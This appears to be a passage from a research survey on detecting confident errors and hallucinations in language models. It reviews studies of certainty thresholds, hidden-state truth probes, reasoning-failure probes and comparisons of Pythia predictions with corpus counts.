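Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if a model, prompted with three examples, gave the exact reference answer in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then put the question in a new context and kept the cases that the model got wrong. One context was the schoolchild's message, and the other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

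Across datasets and contexts, the models got about 2% to 20% of the known questions wrong. For each setting, the researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold, whether the researchers measured certainty by the first token's probability, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy.

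These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all questions. For the base Mistral model with the schoolchild's message, about 20% of 691 errors on TriviaQA had a probability above 0.5. These confident errors were roughly 0.7% of the about 19,600 known questions the model had answered. Instruction tuning raised the confidence of errors, and about 20% of the tuned Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

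Some of these answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, and at least two of the answers are defensible. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of different species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Molly Parker did play the mother in *Lost in Space*, in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. The filters for synonyms and spelling variants would not catch cases like these.

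The probability of the first token can also mislead. When asked what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, an instruction-tuned Llama model answered "hydrogen gas" instead of "hydrogen chloride", with a first-token probability of 0.98. Both answers start with "hydrogen", so that probability barely distinguishes between them. The semantic entropy was also near zero, which is better evidence that the model was confident.

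To check that confident errors were not just noise, Simhi and colleagues measured how many of them recurred in both contexts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors shared 27% of their combined questions, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least confident errors also overlapped far more than chance, at 18%. Confidence seems to be a fairly stable property of the question, so the overlap is only weak evidence that confident errors are a distinct type.

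Another problem with the Alice and Bob context is that it describes Alice as the smarter student but has Bob answer, so a model that predicts text well might confidently predict a mistake. This explanation doesn't apply to the schoolchild's message, which asks for help and gives no reason to expect a wrong answer.

With reasoning models, researchers can also compare problems that are beyond a model with problems it could have solved. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions to mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models and restarted the reasoning many times from different points. They call a failure a capability gap if the estimated chance of success was never above 10%, even from the start, and a near miss if the model could still reach the right answer from every point they tested. In the remaining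 failures, success became unlikely after a particular step.

A probe was trained on hidden states to predict whether a solution was right. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 47% of near misses as more likely right than wrong. The figure was 81% for failures caused by a single step, and within two percentage points of that for capability gaps. An ideal gap score would instead give the strongest warning about problems the model can't solve.

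The problem may be the probe's training rather than the hidden states. A probe trained to predict success rates from the same layers scored near misses better than single-step failures, reversing the first probe's ranking. Subhnil and colleagues also changed several other parts of the training, so they can't attribute the reversal to the change in labels alone.

### Truth probes on realistic statements

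Much of the optimism about hidden states goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones. Many of the false statements were easy to reject, such as one about zebras flying. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) began by reproducing the result, with an average accuracy of about 83% for the best layer of Llama 2 7B.

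They then made the falsehoods more plausible. For each true statement, they used the same model to find false versions whose perplexity was at most about 10% higher than the original's. They kept a true statement only if it ranked among the most plausible 10% of its possible versions, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. The probe was still 74% to 77% accurate on topics it hadn't trained on for Llama 2, depending on the training data, but at most about 65% accurate for OPT 6.7B.

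The Llama result is good evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the probability of the text. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so choosing the more probable statement would often have been wrong.

Servedio and colleagues ran a harder test on answers that the models wrote themselves. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the questions on which about half were right. On these, the same kind of probe averaged only 55% to 60% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Adjusting the decision threshold didn't help.

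A probe can't succeed on this test by recognising difficult questions, because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. But the test leaves out questions that a model always gets wrong, so it doesn't measure how well a probe detects missing facts or consistent errors. The probe read the last token of each statement, although the work on exact answer tokens found that reading the answer itself often works better.

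As with TriLens, a probe that does well on supplied statements may also be detecting a conflict between the text and the model's stored knowledge. That conflict may be weaker or absent when the model writes a false answer itself, because it has often already selected that answer.

### Checking predictions against the training text

For models with public training data, a more direct check is to look at what the text contained. Izzo's comparison of Pythia models with their corpus measures the distance between the model's distribution $p$ and the corpus frequencies $f$ for the next token:

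$$\mathrm{TV}(p, f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - f_t|$$

If a string in the corpus is always followed by the same token, the distance is one minus the model's probability for that token. The distance would be near 1 whether the model confidently predicted a different token or spread its probability thinly over thousands of tokens.

In practice, the second pattern was typical. In Izzo's results for the 12-billion-parameter model, half of the strings in the tenth with the largest distances appeared no more than twice in the corpus, and the model's median entropy for that tenth was about 4.5 nats. In the tenth with the smallest distances, the median string appeared about 22,000 times and the model had almost no uncertainty.

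The model usually seems uncertain where it hasn't learned what the corpus contains, but most of these strings don't call for a fact, so its uncertainty may not reflect missing knowledge. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once and so has only one recorded continuation. The model's entropy was 6.15 nats because many other continuations would have been reasonable. Izzo therefore attributes much of the mismatch for rare strings to the counts, which are too small to estimate the real range of possible continuations.

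The models predicted poorly on common strings with many continuations, and were also too uncertain on some of them. For example, the tag `<type>` appears 18,562 times, and the entropy of its continuations is 3.86 nats in the corpus but 6.88 in the model. These errors were smaller on longer strings. They would cause false alarms in an uncertainty score, not missed confident errors.

Corpus counts are also a limited test of knowledge. They cover exact strings, so they can miss a fact that is worded differently. They can't test questions that never occur in the training text, such as one about an unfamiliar person named Petkov. And if a falsehood is common in the corpus, a model that repeats it will match the counts even though its answer is wrong.

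### Truth and storage

One objection to looking for truth inside a model is that an answer's truth depends on the world. If a minister resigns after training ends, the model's answer about who holds the post becomes false, although the model has not changed. No signal computed from the model and the question alone can detect the resignation. The exceptions to Wang and colleagues' surname rule are similar, since nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the cases that follow the rule.

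This argument is sound, but hidden states can still help to identify true answers. Training text is right about many things, so agreement with stored knowledge is often evidence of truth, as Llama's results on plausible falsehoods suggest. The signal will fail where the training text was wrong, out of date or missing the relevant facts.

An internal signal could, however, reveal that a model has not stored a fact, even if the signal does not track truth, because storage is a property of the model. The results on unassociated hallucinations support this possibility, but page views also work well, so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from recognising obscure names. Such a detector would still miss learned falsehoods, which a model can recall as easily as true facts.

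Guesses from a strong association are harder to classify. In the Petkov example, the model has stored relevant information about the surname, but not about the man. Cheang and colleagues' intervention blocks attention to the whole name, which removes both kinds of information, so it can't distinguish them. Changing only the given name might distinguish them. If the model still answered "Moscow" with the same confidence for many given names, the answer probably came from the surname.

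Invented facts would allow a cleaner experiment. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trains models on statements such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. It also asks the models whether the drug cures malaria, to check that they haven't linked it to every disease. Similar training could produce the ideal pair of models, which differ in a single stored fact. If both also learned equally strong misleading associations, comparing them would show whether a score detects the missing fact even when both models answer with the same confidence.
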